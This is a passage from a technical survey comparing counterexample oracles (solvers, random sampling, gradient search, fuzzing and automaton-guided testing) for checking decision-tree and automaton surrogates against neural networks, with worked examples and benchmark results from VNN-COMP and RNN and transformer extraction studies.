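Enumeration would again be faster for every region in the table that Zhang and colleagues could compile. But on a network with 784 inputs and 180 hidden units in four narrow layers, compiling a region of six pixels took only four minutes on average. That region contains about 3.2 × 10^14 inputs, which would take 3.7 days to enumerate even at a billion a second. They suspect that the number of hidden units per layer matters most. Compiling a network on all its possible inputs is much harder. It took three hours and 153 million nodes for a network with 36 inputs and 25 hidden units, and the network with 64 inputs and ten hidden units exceeded the eight-hour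 limit.

A diagram with a million nodes can serve as the oracle for a small tree, though it is too large for anyone to read in the tree's place. Because the network stays fixed throughout the loop, the bank could compile it once, then turn each new tree into a diagram and combine the two diagrams to get exactly the inputs on which the network and tree disagree. Counting those inputs takes time proportional to the size of the combined diagram, and the count gives the exact fidelity under a uniform distribution over the region. Zhang and colleagues warn that SAT and SMT methods may be faster for a single yes-or-no query.

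In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) also compile networks without a learner, starting from a faster method for compiling each unit. In their case study, they used the compiled form to measure the robustness to small changes of two networks trained on the same handwritten digits. The networks differed greatly in robustness, although both were very accurate.

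### Comparing two networks

If the surrogate is itself a network, such as a compressed copy, the user encodes both networks with the same input variables and asks the solver for an input on which their outputs differ. Narodytska and colleagues define this query for a network and an altered version of it, and for two versions of a network that apply the same preprocessing steps in a different order.

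The second network adds its own unstable units, and bounding the two networks separately can discard most of the available information. The example unit and its compressed counterpart both have outputs ranging from 0 to 20, so separate bounds allow the outputs to differ by 20. But if the pre-activations never differ by more than 0.1, neither do the outputs. Differential verification, which Teuber and colleagues revisited in 2024, tracks such differences from layer to layer. It works best when the units of the two networks correspond, which they do after compression but not in a student with a different architecture. A tree has no units to match, and a search within one leaf doesn't need the technique because the tree's label is fixed there.

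Binary decision diagrams can also test equivalence. For a fixed input order, each function has exactly one reduced diagram, so two compiled networks agree on a region if and only if their diagrams are identical.

### How far solvers reach

The annual VNN-COMP competition compares verifiers on common tasks and hardware. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe 25 sets of tasks, most of which ask whether a network's output meets a condition throughout an input region. α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced the next competition for July 2026. The 2025 tasks covered a wide range of sizes:

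| Task | Network | Inputs | Time limit per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 128 hidden units in one layer | 30 | 20 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 300 units in six layers | 5 | 116 s |
| Traffic signs | Binarized, 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 2,700 to 12,288 | 480 s |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 3,072 | 100 s |

The largest network, the image classifier VGGNet-16, had 138 million parameters. These figures describe the networks in the tasks, and verifiers do not answer every query about them within the time limit.

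The competition's safeNLP task is the closest to checking the leaves of a credit tree. In each query, as in a leaf query, the verifier must decide whether a two-class network assigns the same class to every point in a box, here in 30 dimensions. The competition included 1,080 of these queries, with a limit of 20 seconds each. At that limit, eight leaves would take at most 160 seconds a round, or just over two hours for 50 rounds.

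The image tasks are less informative because their regions usually contain only slight changes to one picture. Within such a region, most units stay on or stay off, even in a network with millions of parameters. Far more units can switch between on and off within a leaf that covers incomes from $50,000 to $150,000, so a much smaller credit network may be harder to check.

The number of inputs also affects difficulty. PyRAT splits the input ranges for smaller problems and the hidden units for larger ones. Halving every range once gives 32 boxes for five inputs, but more than a million for 20. Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in difficulty. One competition task, Relusplitter, rewrites networks to make more of their units unstable without changing their outputs. The competition allowed three times as long for the rewritten versions.

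α,β-CROWN's developers report that a new technique cut the total running time for verifying neural Lyapunov functions by more than half. This kind of task took up to 8.9 hours in the experiments with learned controllers.

There is no theoretical guarantee that every query will become easy. Another VNN-COMP task turns formulas from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into ReLU networks. A formula with *v* variables and *c* clauses becomes a network with *v* inputs and *c* + 2*v* hidden units, and finding a suitable input solves the formula. A polynomial-time method for all ReLU queries would therefore prove P = NP.

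Until October 2026, the same translation also supported the stronger claim that ReLU queries need exponential time. If 3-SAT needs exponential time, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, then so do ReLU queries, because the networks grow only in proportion to the formulas. That month an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis with a proof that a computer checked step by step, as Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), so this argument no longer works. ReLU queries remain NP-hard, and whether P = NP is still open.

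### Rounding errors

A solver's answer applies to the constraints, which can differ slightly from the program the bank runs. One source of error is the solver's tolerance, since MILP solvers typically accept *z* = 0.00001 as zero. If the user measures income in dollars, the example unit has *u* = 20,000, and the constraint *y* ≤ *uz* lets a unit that should be off output 0.2. If *u* were carelessly set to 10 million, the unit could output 100. Rescaled features and tight limits keep this error small, but any error can matter when the margin is close to zero.

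The software that runs the network also introduces errors. In VNN-COMP 2025, some verifiers left the network outputs out of their counterexamples or listed outputs that did not match those of onnxruntime, which the organisers used to check them. The organisers therefore ignored the listed outputs and ran the network again on each input. A refinement loop should likewise rerun each counterexample on the exact version of the network in use, and discard any that fail.

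A false proof is more dangerous because it comes with no input to check. If verifiers disagree, the competition accepts a counterexample that passes checking over any claimed proof. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Every query in the SoundnessBench task has a counterexample that is hard to find by gradient search, so a verifier that reports a proof for one of these queries almost certainly has a bug. Yang and colleagues note that verifiers have repeatedly given wrong answers in these competitions.

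A tolerance τ protects against small errors. For a reliable proof, the user asks the solver for an input with a margin of at most τ instead of below zero. If there is none, rounding errors smaller than τ can't change the label anywhere in the leaf. For reliable counterexamples, the user asks for a margin of −τ or lower. Inputs with margins between −τ and τ remain undecided, and a lender may want a person to review such applications anyway.

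Exact arithmetic, as in the rational solver that Teuber and colleagues used in 2021, removes the solver's rounding errors but not the deployed network's. PyRAT's developers say that its bounds also account for floating-point rounding. Compressing a network by quantization changes it more than rounding does. Tao and colleagues point out that a property of a network with floating-point weights may fail after quantization, so a proof for the original doesn't carry over to a quantized copy on a phone. Checking the quantized arithmetic bit by bit is PSPACE-hard, which makes it at least as hard as NP-complete problems and probably harder.

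Binarized networks avoid most of these problems because each unit only performs a count. Their solvers can also write out each proof for a separate program to check. In their tests, Yang and colleagues obtained checked proofs for 99 per cent of the queries that had no counterexample, compared with 62 per cent for the best earlier method. The checker exposed a bug in their solver during development. When they wrote, ordinary neural network verifiers had no fully verified proof checker.

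## One small network searched by all four oracles

The network below, which was constructed rather than trained, has two inputs and one hidden unit, so it is small enough to search by hand. It agrees with its surrogate on 99.86 per cent of inputs. They disagree only in a corner of the input space that most gradient searches move away from.

The inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ lie between 0 and 1, and *u* is their sum. The network's score is

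*s* = *u* − 1 − 20·ReLU(*u* − 1.9),

and its label is positive if *s* ≥ 0. The surrogate's label is positive if *u* ≥ 1.

Up to *u* = 1.9 the hidden unit is off, so *s* = *u* − 1 and the two models agree. Above 1.9 the unit is on and *s* = 37 − 19*u*. The score drops from 0.9 at *u* = 1.9 to −1 at *u* = 2, crossing zero at *u* = 37/19, or about 1.947. Beyond that point the network's label is negative and the surrogate's is positive. The disagreements fill a right triangle that has its right angle at (1, 1) and two sides of length 1/19, and it covers 1/722 of the square. In a credit model, such a corner might contain applications that look implausibly good.

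### Sampling and gradients

Uniform random sampling needs 722 draws on average to hit the triangle, or 361 if it draws only from the surrogate's positive region. The standard test for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 uses 300 draws from the whole square, and all of them miss with probability (1 − 1/722)^300, or 0.66. The test is working as specified, because a disagreement rate of 0.14 per cent is well within the 1 per cent it tolerates. To find the triangle, the user has to choose a smaller ε. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* uses Angluin's schedule of draws. With ε = 0.001, that schedule allows 3,689 draws in the first round, which reduces the chance of missing the triangle to 0.6 per cent.

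Gradient search does worse. The oracle takes steps that lower *s* where the surrogate's label is positive. Between *u* = 1 and *u* = 1.9, lowering *s* means lowering *u*, so every small step leads away from the corner. The search halts at *u* = 1, where both models change their label. When the search starts below *u* = 1, the oracle takes steps that raise *s* and halts at the same boundary.

Only starts with *u* above 1.9 succeed, because *s* falls towards the corner in that region. They make up 1 in 200 starts, and more than a quarter of them are already disagreements before the first step. With 20 steps per start and the equivalent of three evaluations per step, 200 starts take about 12,000 evaluations, about 17 times as many as random sampling needs.

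A different objective solves the problem. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes DeepXplore, a search algorithm that looks for inputs that activate new units and make several networks give different outputs. Similarly, the oracle could minimise *s* − 2(*u* − 1.9), which rewards a higher pre-activation of the hidden unit. Everywhere in the square, this objective falls as *u* rises. With sign steps of 0.05, both inputs reach 1 within 20 steps, so the search reaches the corner from any start in at most 60 evaluations.

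The reward must use the pre-activation, because the ReLU's output is flat while the unit is off. The reward's weight must also exceed 1, or the search still moves away from the corner. In a network with thousands of units, the oracle would have no information about which unit to reward.

### Fuzzing

A coverage-guided fuzzer can exploit the hidden unit without a gradient. The first input with *u* above 1.9 is also the first to switch on this unit, so the fuzzer keeps that input even if the two models agree on it. Suppose this input is (0.96, 0.96), where *s* = 0.52. If the fuzzer adds uniform noise of up to ±0.05 to each coordinate and clips the result at 1, the mutant lands in the corner about one time in four.

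Clipping raises the success rate considerably here, since a fuzzer that instead discarded mutants outside the square would succeed only 14 per cent of the time. Odena and Goodfellow clip their mutated images, and the fuzzer in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* also moves mutants back into the permitted box. That fuzzer can also use a gradient step as a mutation. From (0.96, 0.96), one sign step of 0.05 with clipping reaches (1, 1).

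The harder part is getting *u* above 1.9. With uniformly drawn seeds this takes 200 draws on average, so the whole search can take little more than 200 evaluations. But a fuzzer that starts from the single seed (0.75, 0.75) can't get above *u* = 1.6 in one mutation. The hidden unit stays off, so no mutant increases neuron coverage, and the fuzzer discards them all and never gets past 1.6.

Tracking the output score would help with this. If a score counts as new when it is more than 0.05 from every recorded score, the fuzzer keeps a mutant at *u* = 1.56 and can climb from there. But a fuzzer that tracks only the score would discard (0.96, 0.96), because its score of 0.52 is too close to the seed's 0.5. Tracking both the score and the hidden unit avoids both problems.

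### The solver's two branches

A MILP solver splits the surrogate's positive region into two branches. With the unit off, the lowest score is 0, at *u* = 1, which still gives a positive label. With the unit on, the lowest score is −1, at *u* = 2, so the most-violating counterexample is (1, 1). The unit is always off in the surrogate's negative region, so the solver can prove that the surrogate and the network agree there without branching.

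Branch and bound doesn't have to split the positive region. The unit's pre-activation ranges from −0.9 to 0.1 there, so the relaxed unit outputs at most 0.1(*u* − 1) and the relaxed score is at least 1 − *u*. This bound is lowest at (1, 1), where it equals −1. The real network also scores −1 there, so the first candidate is a genuine counterexample.

The minimum of the branch with the unit off is exactly zero, so rounding could produce a false counterexample at *u* = 1 with a score of −0.00000001. Requiring a small margin prevents this. An experiment in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) used a margin of 0.0001. In the two-input example, that margin would hide only the disagreements in a strip about 0.000005 wide along the edge of the corner.

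### A correction that makes the surrogate worse

The learner now has to use the counterexample at *u* = 2. Suppose it adds the rule "negative if *u* ≥ *t*", with *t* midway between the nearest known positive and negative points. Quinlan, in *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5*, describes a decision-tree program that chooses its thresholds from such midpoints. If the highest known positive point is at *u* = 1.5, then *t* = 1.75. Every input between 1.75 and 1.947 now gets the wrong label, and the disagreement rate rises from 0.14 to 3.0 per cent. Further rounds with the solver give:

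| Surrogate is positive for | Disagreement rate | Next worst point | Network's score there |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u* ≥ 1 | 0.14% | *u* = 2 | −1 |
| 1 ≤ *u* < 1.75 | 3.0% | *u* = 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 ≤ *u* < 1.95 | 0.0135% | just below *u* = 1.95 | −0.05 |
| 1 ≤ *u* < 1.925 | 0.14% | *u* = 1.925 | 0.425 |
| 1 ≤ *u* < 1.9375 | 0.057% | *u* = 1.9375 | 0.19 |
| 1 ≤ *u* < 1.94375 | 0.020% | *u* = 1.94375 | 0.07 |

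If the budget ran out after the first correction, the loop would end with a surrogate more than 20 times worse than the original.

The jump to 3.0 per cent was caused by the wide gap between the labelled points, not by the solver's preference for the worst point. A random disagreement from the corner lies at *u* = 1.965 on average, which would give *t* = 1.73 and a disagreement rate of 3.4 per cent. The learner can easily narrow the gap. If it had kept 300 random draws that all missed the corner, its highest known positive point would typically have been near *u* = 1.91, and the first correction would have lowered the disagreement rate to about 0.05 per cent. Ten membership queries, each halving the gap between 1.5 and 2, would have lowered it to about 0.001 per cent or less.

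The second jump, from 0.0135 back to 0.14 per cent, is partly bad luck. The threshold 1.95 was within 0.003 of the true boundary, while the next midpoint, 1.925, is 0.022 away. The learner still made progress, because the gap between the known positive and negative points halved from 0.1 to 0.05. The gap halves again in every later round, even when the disagreement rate rises.

*Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (2025) applies a similar idea in many dimensions. Its learner proposes a central point among the remaining possible parameters, and each counterexample rules out that point and everything on one side of it. The paper proves its method always terminates. But the loop in the two-input example would never end with an exact solver, because every midpoint is a finite decimal and 37/19 isn't. If the solver ignores scores within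 0.0001 of zero, the loop ends after halving the 0.1 gap at most 14 times.

### Ten inputs

The same construction works for any number of inputs *d*. Let *u* be the sum of all the inputs, and shift both thresholds:

*s* = *u* − (*d* − 1) − 20·ReLU(*u* − *d* + 0.1),

with a surrogate that is positive if *u* ≥ *d* − 1. The disagreements still begin at a distance of 1/19 from the corner along each edge, and their volume is (1/19)^*d*/*d*!. For *d* = 10 this is about 4.5 × 10^−20. A machine running a billion uniform draws a second would need about 700 years on average to find one.

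Drawing only from the surrogate's positive region reduces this to 6.1 trillion draws, or less than two hours on the same machine. Gradient search on the original score is still a poor choice, because the hidden unit is on for only one in 10 billion starts from that region. A fuzzer that tracks only this unit must also find one of those inputs first. The solver still has one hidden unit and two branches. Each branch is now a linear program with ten variables, and the solver returns the corner where every input is 1.

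If inputs were uniform, nobody would ever come across one of these disagreements by chance. They matter if real inputs cluster near the corner, or if someone has a reason to look for them.

### Comparison with trained networks

The construction isolates one property that each oracle depends on: sampling depends on the volume of the disagreements, gradient search on the slope of the score, fuzzing on an unseen unit, and the solver on the number of unstable units. It can't show how often these properties help or hinder a search in practice, and the ranking can be quite different for trained networks.

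Gradient search usually does much better than the constructed example's one start in 200 would suggest, though it still misses some counterexamples. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) compared PGD with an exact solver on networks that classify handwritten digits. Both searched for small changes to an image that would make the network mislabel it. Among the correctly classified images for which such a change existed, PGD found one for 89 per cent when each pixel could change by up to 0.1. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 0.4, it found one for 57 per cent at that limit.

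Fuzzing looks better in the example than it often is, because the only uncovered unit also causes the disagreement. Ordinary tests often leave units uncovered. *DeepXplore* (2017) reports that 10,000 test images left between 16 and 42 per cent of the neurons uncovered in three digit-recognition networks. But covering more units need not reveal more errors. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested coverage measures on language models and found that inputs causing errors added only 0.32 per cent more coverage than inputs with harmless noise. Using neuron coverage to guide the search increased the number of adversarial inputs by less than 5 per cent. Fuzzing also does better than gradient search in the example, whereas Yang and colleagues (2022) found the reverse.

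The solver's advantage depends on the network having so few unstable units. Tjeng and colleagues measured verification times for two digit networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each. The network with an average of 121 unstable units per query took 3.5 seconds, while the one with 546 took 136 seconds.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built a closer match to the constructed corner by training networks to give a wrong label at chosen points and correct labels nearby. They planted 206 counterexamples that PGD missed even with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. Solvers limited to 100 seconds per query also missed most of them. Some of the networks had ten inputs, like the larger example above, but more than 3,000 hidden units. On those, no verifier found more than a quarter of the planted counterexamples. A complete solver may still time out on a network of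 moderate size when a disagreement is this well hidden.

The example also makes the surrogate's task easier by letting it test the sum *u* directly. An ordinary decision tree has to split on *x*₁ or *x*₂. With the single split *x*₁ ≥ 0.5, it disagrees with the two-input network on about a quarter of the square, mostly beside the diagonal *u* = 1. Random sampling would find one of these errors in about four draws. A solver searching for the most-violating counterexample would still return (1, 1), because the score there is −1 and no disagreement near the diagonal has a score above 0.5 in absolute value.

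## Oracles compared on automata extracted from recurrent networks

A fair comparison of oracles keeps the network and the learner fixed and changes only the oracle. Researchers have come closest to this with recurrent neural networks (RNNs). In these experiments, the surrogate is a finite automaton and the learner is Angluin's L* algorithm (1987).

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states. It moves to another state or stays in the same one with each symbol it reads, and it accepts a word if it ends in an accepting state. For example, an automaton that accepts exactly the words with an odd number of 1s needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and switches between them only when it reads a 1.

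L* discovers the states through membership queries. It keeps a table with words as rows and endings as columns, and each cell records whether the network accepts the word followed by the ending. Words with identical rows share a state. In the example, the only ending at first is the empty one. The network rejects the empty word and "0" but accepts "1", so "1" gets a separate state. The network accepts "10" and rejects "11", so their rows match existing ones, and L* proposes the two-state automaton. If the oracle returns a counterexample, L* adds parts of it to the table, which separates words that had shared a state.

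L* always proposes the smallest automaton that fits all the answers so far. Every oracle that finds all the counterexamples therefore leads to the same final automaton, as Muškardin (2024) explains in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*. If two oracles lead to different automata, at least one of them missed a counterexample or ran out of time.

### Checking the automaton against the network's states

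An RNN stores what it has read so far in a state vector, a list of numbers that it updates with each symbol. The oracle introduced by Weiss and colleagues divides the space of these vectors into regions and treats each region as one state of a second automaton. One sample vector from each region determines its label and transitions. The second automaton and L*'s hypothesis both approximate the network, so if they differ, at least one of them is wrong. The oracle finds out which:

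1. Walk through both automata in parallel, trying short words first.
2. If the network and the hypothesis label a word differently, return it as a counterexample.
3. If two words lead to the same region but to different states of the hypothesis, find an ending after which the hypothesis accepts one and rejects the other. Run the network on both extended words.
4. If the network and the hypothesis disagree on either of these, return that word. Otherwise the region is too coarse, so split it and start again.
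5. If the walk ends without a conflict, accept the hypothesis.

Suppose the network recognises balanced parentheses, and "(" and "((" lead to the same region but to different states of the hypothesis. The ending ")" distinguishes them, because the hypothesis accepts "()" and rejects "(()". If the network does the same, the hypothesis is right about both words, and "(" and "((" need separate regions. A support vector machine, a classifier that leaves as wide a gap as possible between two groups, then splits the region.

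This oracle needs the network's internal state, and it can find counterexamples but cannot prove that a hypothesis matches the network. Weiss and colleagues note that the two automata can match each other without matching the network. This risk is greatest at the start, when there is only one region, so they make the first split along up to ten dimensions at once and check a few extra words before accepting a hypothesis. When they removed both precautions, extraction from networks trained on random five-state automata typically stopped at about two states, and agreement with the networks fell from at least 99 per cent to between 63 and 75 per cent.

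The simplest alternative to the partition-based oracle is one that draws random words. Weiss and colleagues compared the two on the Tomita grammars, a standard benchmark of seven small languages over the symbols 0 and 1. The random oracle recovered all seven in about ten seconds each, while the partition-based oracle took less than one second.

The gap was much wider for balanced parentheses with the letters a to z mixed in. Weiss and colleagues gave each oracle 400 seconds on two common kinds of RNN, a GRU and an LSTM:

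| Network | Oracle | Counterexamples | Deepest nesting learned | Agreement on training words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Partition | 10 | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | Random words | 2 | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | Partition | 9 | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | Random words | 3 | 3 | 94.19% |

L* learns a deeper level of nesting only if the oracle finds a word with that nesting, and random words seldom have it. Only one of the 614,656 four-symbol words over this alphabet is "(())". The partition-based oracle found each of its counterexamples within 14 seconds, while the random sampler took 231 seconds to find its third counterexample for the LSTM.

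### Testing from the hypothesis's own states

Muškardin proposes a third oracle that, like random sampling, needs only the network's outputs. It uses the hypothesis to choose tests that return to states L* has already identified and explore new paths from there.

This helps most when a language has a sink, a state that no later symbol can leave. The second Tomita grammar accepts only repetitions of "10". Only one of the 1,024 possible ten-symbol words avoids the sink, so longer random words give almost no information about the other states. A guided test can start with "1010" and continue from there.

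Muškardin trained an RNN with two hidden layers of 50 units on each Tomita grammar, until it classified all training and test words correctly. L* then ran with each of the three oracles for up to 500 seconds. The table gives the number of states in the final automaton, with the number of counterexamples in brackets:

| Words in the grammar | States the grammar needs | Partition | Random words | Guided tests |
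|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Only 1s | 2 | 2 (1) | 25 (4) | 46 (11) |
| 2. Repetitions of 10 | 3 | 3 (2) | 8 (3) | 44 (11) |
| 3. No odd run of 1s with an odd run of 0s later | 5 | 5 (3) | 5 (3) | 3,945 (85) |
| 4. No 000 | 4 | 4 (1) | 4 (1) | 4 (1) |
| 5. Even numbers of 0s and of 1s | 4 | 5 (3) | 32 (6) | 4,953 (115) |
| 6. Numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of 3 | 3 | 11,975 (67) | 318 (6) | 15,084 (121) |
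| 7. 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s | 5 | 2 (1) | 5 (1) | 33 (7) |

The large automata reflect mistakes in the networks. Every network except the fourth misclassifies some words despite its perfect score, and guided testing found such words for all six. The five-state automaton for grammar 3 therefore matches the grammar exactly but only approximates the network.

The partition-based oracle did worst on grammar 7, where it accepted a two-state automaton although the grammar itself needs five states. Weiss and colleagues recovered this grammar in their own experiments, but the first counterexample came from the extra random words, not the partition.

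The table shows one representative run for each case, and other runs can end differently. Muškardin also followed a network trained on grammar 3 round by round, counting the tests each oracle needed to refute the current automaton:

| Round | Random words: states | Random words: tests | Guided: states | Guided: tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 33,929 | 5 | 1,428 |
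| 4 | 21 | 20,143 | 26 | 11 |
| 5 | 25 | 30,111 | 39 | 124 |
| 6 | 46 | None found | 257 | 12 |

In round 3 both automata matched the grammar, so the next counterexample had to be a mistake by the network. Guided testing found one with a twenty-fourth of the tests that random sampling needed. After that, guided testing needed at most 124 tests per counterexample, and its automaton reached 431 states by round 10, because each larger automaton provided more states to start from. Random sampling remained slow because it does not use the automaton.

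Random sampling ended with 46 states, compared with five in the first table. Stricter settings this time may explain the difference. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the settings Muškardin used for another language, the sampler would have stopped after 6,685 draws in round 3 and accepted the five-state automaton.

### Refuting the other oracles' final automata

Muškardin then tested the final automata directly, using networks trained on balanced parentheses. The partition-based oracle had stopped after two counterexamples, and guided testing found more, each in under five seconds. The random sampler had also stopped after two, the second of which took 2,163 tests. Guided testing then needed 15 to 354 tests, 166 on average, to find each further counterexample.

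A variant that prefers symbols that move the hypothesis to a different state needed only 1 to 14 tests. It suits this language because only parentheses, not letters, should change the state.

The random sampler had accepted its final automaton at ε = 0.001. The results of guided testing don't contradict this, because the sampler drew words of 4 to 20 symbols uniformly from the alphabet, and such words are rarely well nested.

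These tests don't show whether the other oracles could refute the automata that guided testing accepts. The results also vary with the network. The partition-based oracle stopped after two counterexamples here, but found nine and ten for the networks of Weiss and colleagues.

### Model size as a measure of accuracy

Muškardin treats the largest automaton as the most accurate. This makes sense for L*, because it adds a state only when it has evidence from the network, and every counterexample forces at least one new state. A larger automaton therefore contains more distinctions that the network makes. But Muškardin also recognises that two automata of different sizes may each be right where the other is wrong, so the refutation tests were needed.

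An automaton's size also doesn't measure how often it disagrees with the network. Random sampling needed 33,929 tests to refute the five-state automaton for grammar 3, which suggests that it disagrees with the network on roughly 0.003 per cent of random words. The five-state automaton would be more useful for understanding the network's usual behaviour than the 3,945-state one, which is too large for a person to read.

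The winning entry in TAYSIR, a 2023 competition for extracting simple surrogates, shows the same trade-off. *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023) reports an 18-state automaton with an error rate of 0.0002 per cent on the competition's hidden data. A stronger oracle still found many counterexamples, and the automaton grew substantially. For another network, enlarging the automaton from 200 to 7,708 states reduced the error rate only from 0.12 to 0.075 per cent.

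A large automaton can still be a poor surrogate. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM on simple email addresses, with perfect training and test scores. Their partition-based oracle quickly found mistakes in the network, such as accepting "25.net", which has no @ sign. The random sampler found no counterexample in 400 seconds beyond the one it had been given. Yet the last automaton that L* completed with the partition-based oracle had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training words, so it wasn't a usable surrogate.

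A faster oracle would not have helped much when Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from imperfectly trained RNNs. In one set of extractions, an equivalence query took less than 1.5 seconds on average, but in every run with a 1,000-second limit, L* spent more than 314 seconds on a single update of its automaton. Fidelity on a separate sample of words would be a better measure of the surrogate than its size.

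### Searching for violations of a property

Sometimes the user doesn't need a surrogate for the whole network, only an answer to one question about it. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, start from a property, written as an automaton that accepts every word the network is allowed to accept. A violation is a word that the network accepts and the property forbids. Their method uses the property to guide the refinement loop:

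1. L* proposes an automaton.
2. A standard algorithm checks whether this automaton accepts any forbidden word.
3. If it does, run the network on that word. If the network accepts it too, report a violation and stop. If not, the word is a counterexample, so return it to L*.
4. If the automaton accepts no forbidden word, draw random words and look for one that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. Return it to L*, or report that the property holds, up to the sampling error, if there is none.

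Step 3 finds counterexamples with very little computation. The automaton is small enough to check exactly, and a single run of the network either confirms each suspected violation or corrects the automaton.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods. Pure sampling draws random words and checks them against the property without building an automaton. Extraction first runs L* with a random-word oracle to the end and only then checks the property. The tests used 30 LSTMs trained on random automata with up to 30 states, and 138 pairs of a network and a property, with a limit of ten minutes each:

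| Method | Mean time | Mean length of violation | Pairs with a violation found | Mean membership queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 92 s | 111 | 122 | 286,063 |
| Extraction first | 444 s | 7 | 30 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed search | 21 s | 11 | 109 | 28,318 |

Extracting an automaton before checking the property did badly because it meant trying to learn the network's entire behavior first. This method's final automata had 319 states on average, compared with 26 for the property-directed search. Pure sampling found violations in 13 more cases than the property-directed search, but it used ten times as many queries and its violations were ten times as long.

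Short violations are easier to explain. In one case, the network wrongly accepted "abcee", and "abce" formed a loop in the extracted automaton. Repeating the loop 1 to 100 times always gave another word that the network wrongly accepted. Khmelnitsky and colleagues found such repeatable faults behind 81 of the 109 violations. Pure sampling does not produce an automaton in which to look for them.

Property-directed search had little speed advantage in a second experiment, on networks trained to recognise chains of contact between people in places such as a hospital and a school. The property allowed only chains in which each person had met the next at some time. Violations were common, so pure sampling found them in 0.48 seconds on average, compared with 0.41 for property-directed search. The violations found by sampling averaged 13 people in length, while those found by property-directed search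 were always a single pair. The automata built by property-directed search had only two states, which was enough to find the fault but far too few to describe the network.

The same order would suit the credit tree. If a lender's policy forbids loans above a certain share of income, the oracle can first look for a leaf that breaks the rule, then run the network on an application from that leaf.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

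A transformer has no state vector that it updates symbol by symbol, so the partition-based oracle does not apply to it directly. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) instead partitions the activations just before the final output layer. The surrogates are Moore machines, automata whose states can carry any label from a fixed set, not just "accept" or "reject".

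The experiment used three small one-layer transformers for each of seven languages, trained on sequences of 32 symbols. In 19 of the 21 cases, the extraction recovered the machine that had generated the training labels in at most 0.3 seconds. The other two extractions reached the 30-second time limit.

Recovering that machine is not always a success for the oracle, because the transformer may have learned something else. For words with an odd number of 1s, the oracle accepted the correct two-state machine in two of three runs. But near the end of 100-symbol sequences, the extracted machines matched the transformers' predictions only 50 per cent of the time on average, no better than chance. The oracle's walk had covered only short words, where the transformers were still right. A few random words of 100 symbols would almost certainly have exposed the disagreement.

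Extraction was more informative when Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on words that belong to the language. The transformers trained on words made up only of 1s never saw a 0, and they did not learn that any word containing a 0 is outside the language. The extracted machines had no state for such words either and agreed with the transformers on every test prediction, so they reproduced the networks' error, as a surrogate should.

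Guided testing needs no internal states, and Muškardin and colleagues used it unchanged on the competition's transformers. Random sampling is just as easy to apply in other settings, as in da Silva and Yovine's bracket-matching experiment. Their learner builds tree automata, which, unlike finite automata, can describe unlimited nesting.

The version that recorded every unbalanced string as rejected produced a tree automaton with two states. A second version ran the transformer on unbalanced strings too and passed the answers to the learner. The transformer accepted 9,535 of the 12,001 unbalanced strings that the learner tried, and the automaton grew to 53 states. The second version used 13,594 membership queries, compared with 136 for the first. The two versions gave identical results for 15 artificial targets that were nested languages, so the extra queries enlarge the automaton only when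 the target accepts unbalanced strings.

In the first version, no oracle would have revealed these disagreements, because the oracle compared the automaton with the answers given to the learner. For unbalanced strings, those answers did not come from the transformer.

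## Whether to return any counterexample, the worst one or a random one

A wrong surrogate usually disagrees with its network on many inputs. The oracle can return the first such input it finds, keep searching for the one with the largest disagreement, or draw one at random. This choice can affect whether refinement ends, how many rounds it needs and how long each round takes.

*Learning Deterministic One-Counter Automata in Polynomial Time* (2025) notes that L* runs in time polynomial in the size of the smallest correct automaton if the oracle always returns a minimal counterexample. Otherwise, the running time also depends on the length of the longest counterexample. A counterexample of 1,000 symbols can add 1,000 rows to the table, even if one of three symbols would have revealed the same missing state.

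### Smallest counterexamples

Jha and Seshia (2014), in *Are There Good Mistakes?*, asked whether better counterexamples let a loop learn anything it otherwise couldn't. They studied program synthesis, where a learner proposes programs and a verifier looks for errors in them. In their model, a program is a set of natural numbers, each standing for a possible behaviour. The verifier returns a number that is in the proposed set but not in the target set, if there is one. The learner also receives a stream of numbers that belong to the target. It succeeds if it eventually settles on the target for good, even if it can't tell that it has.

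The minimal counterexample is the smallest number the verifier could return. The order is fixed in advance, for example from short program runs to long ones, so a minimal counterexample need not be a severe error. Jha and Seshia proved that loops with minimal counterexamples can learn exactly the same families of sets as loops with arbitrary ones. One half of the proof is immediate, because a loop that works with any counterexample also works with minimal ones. For the other half, Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, show how a learner can find the minimal counterexample itself:

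1. The verifier returns some counterexample *c*, so the smallest one is at most *c*.
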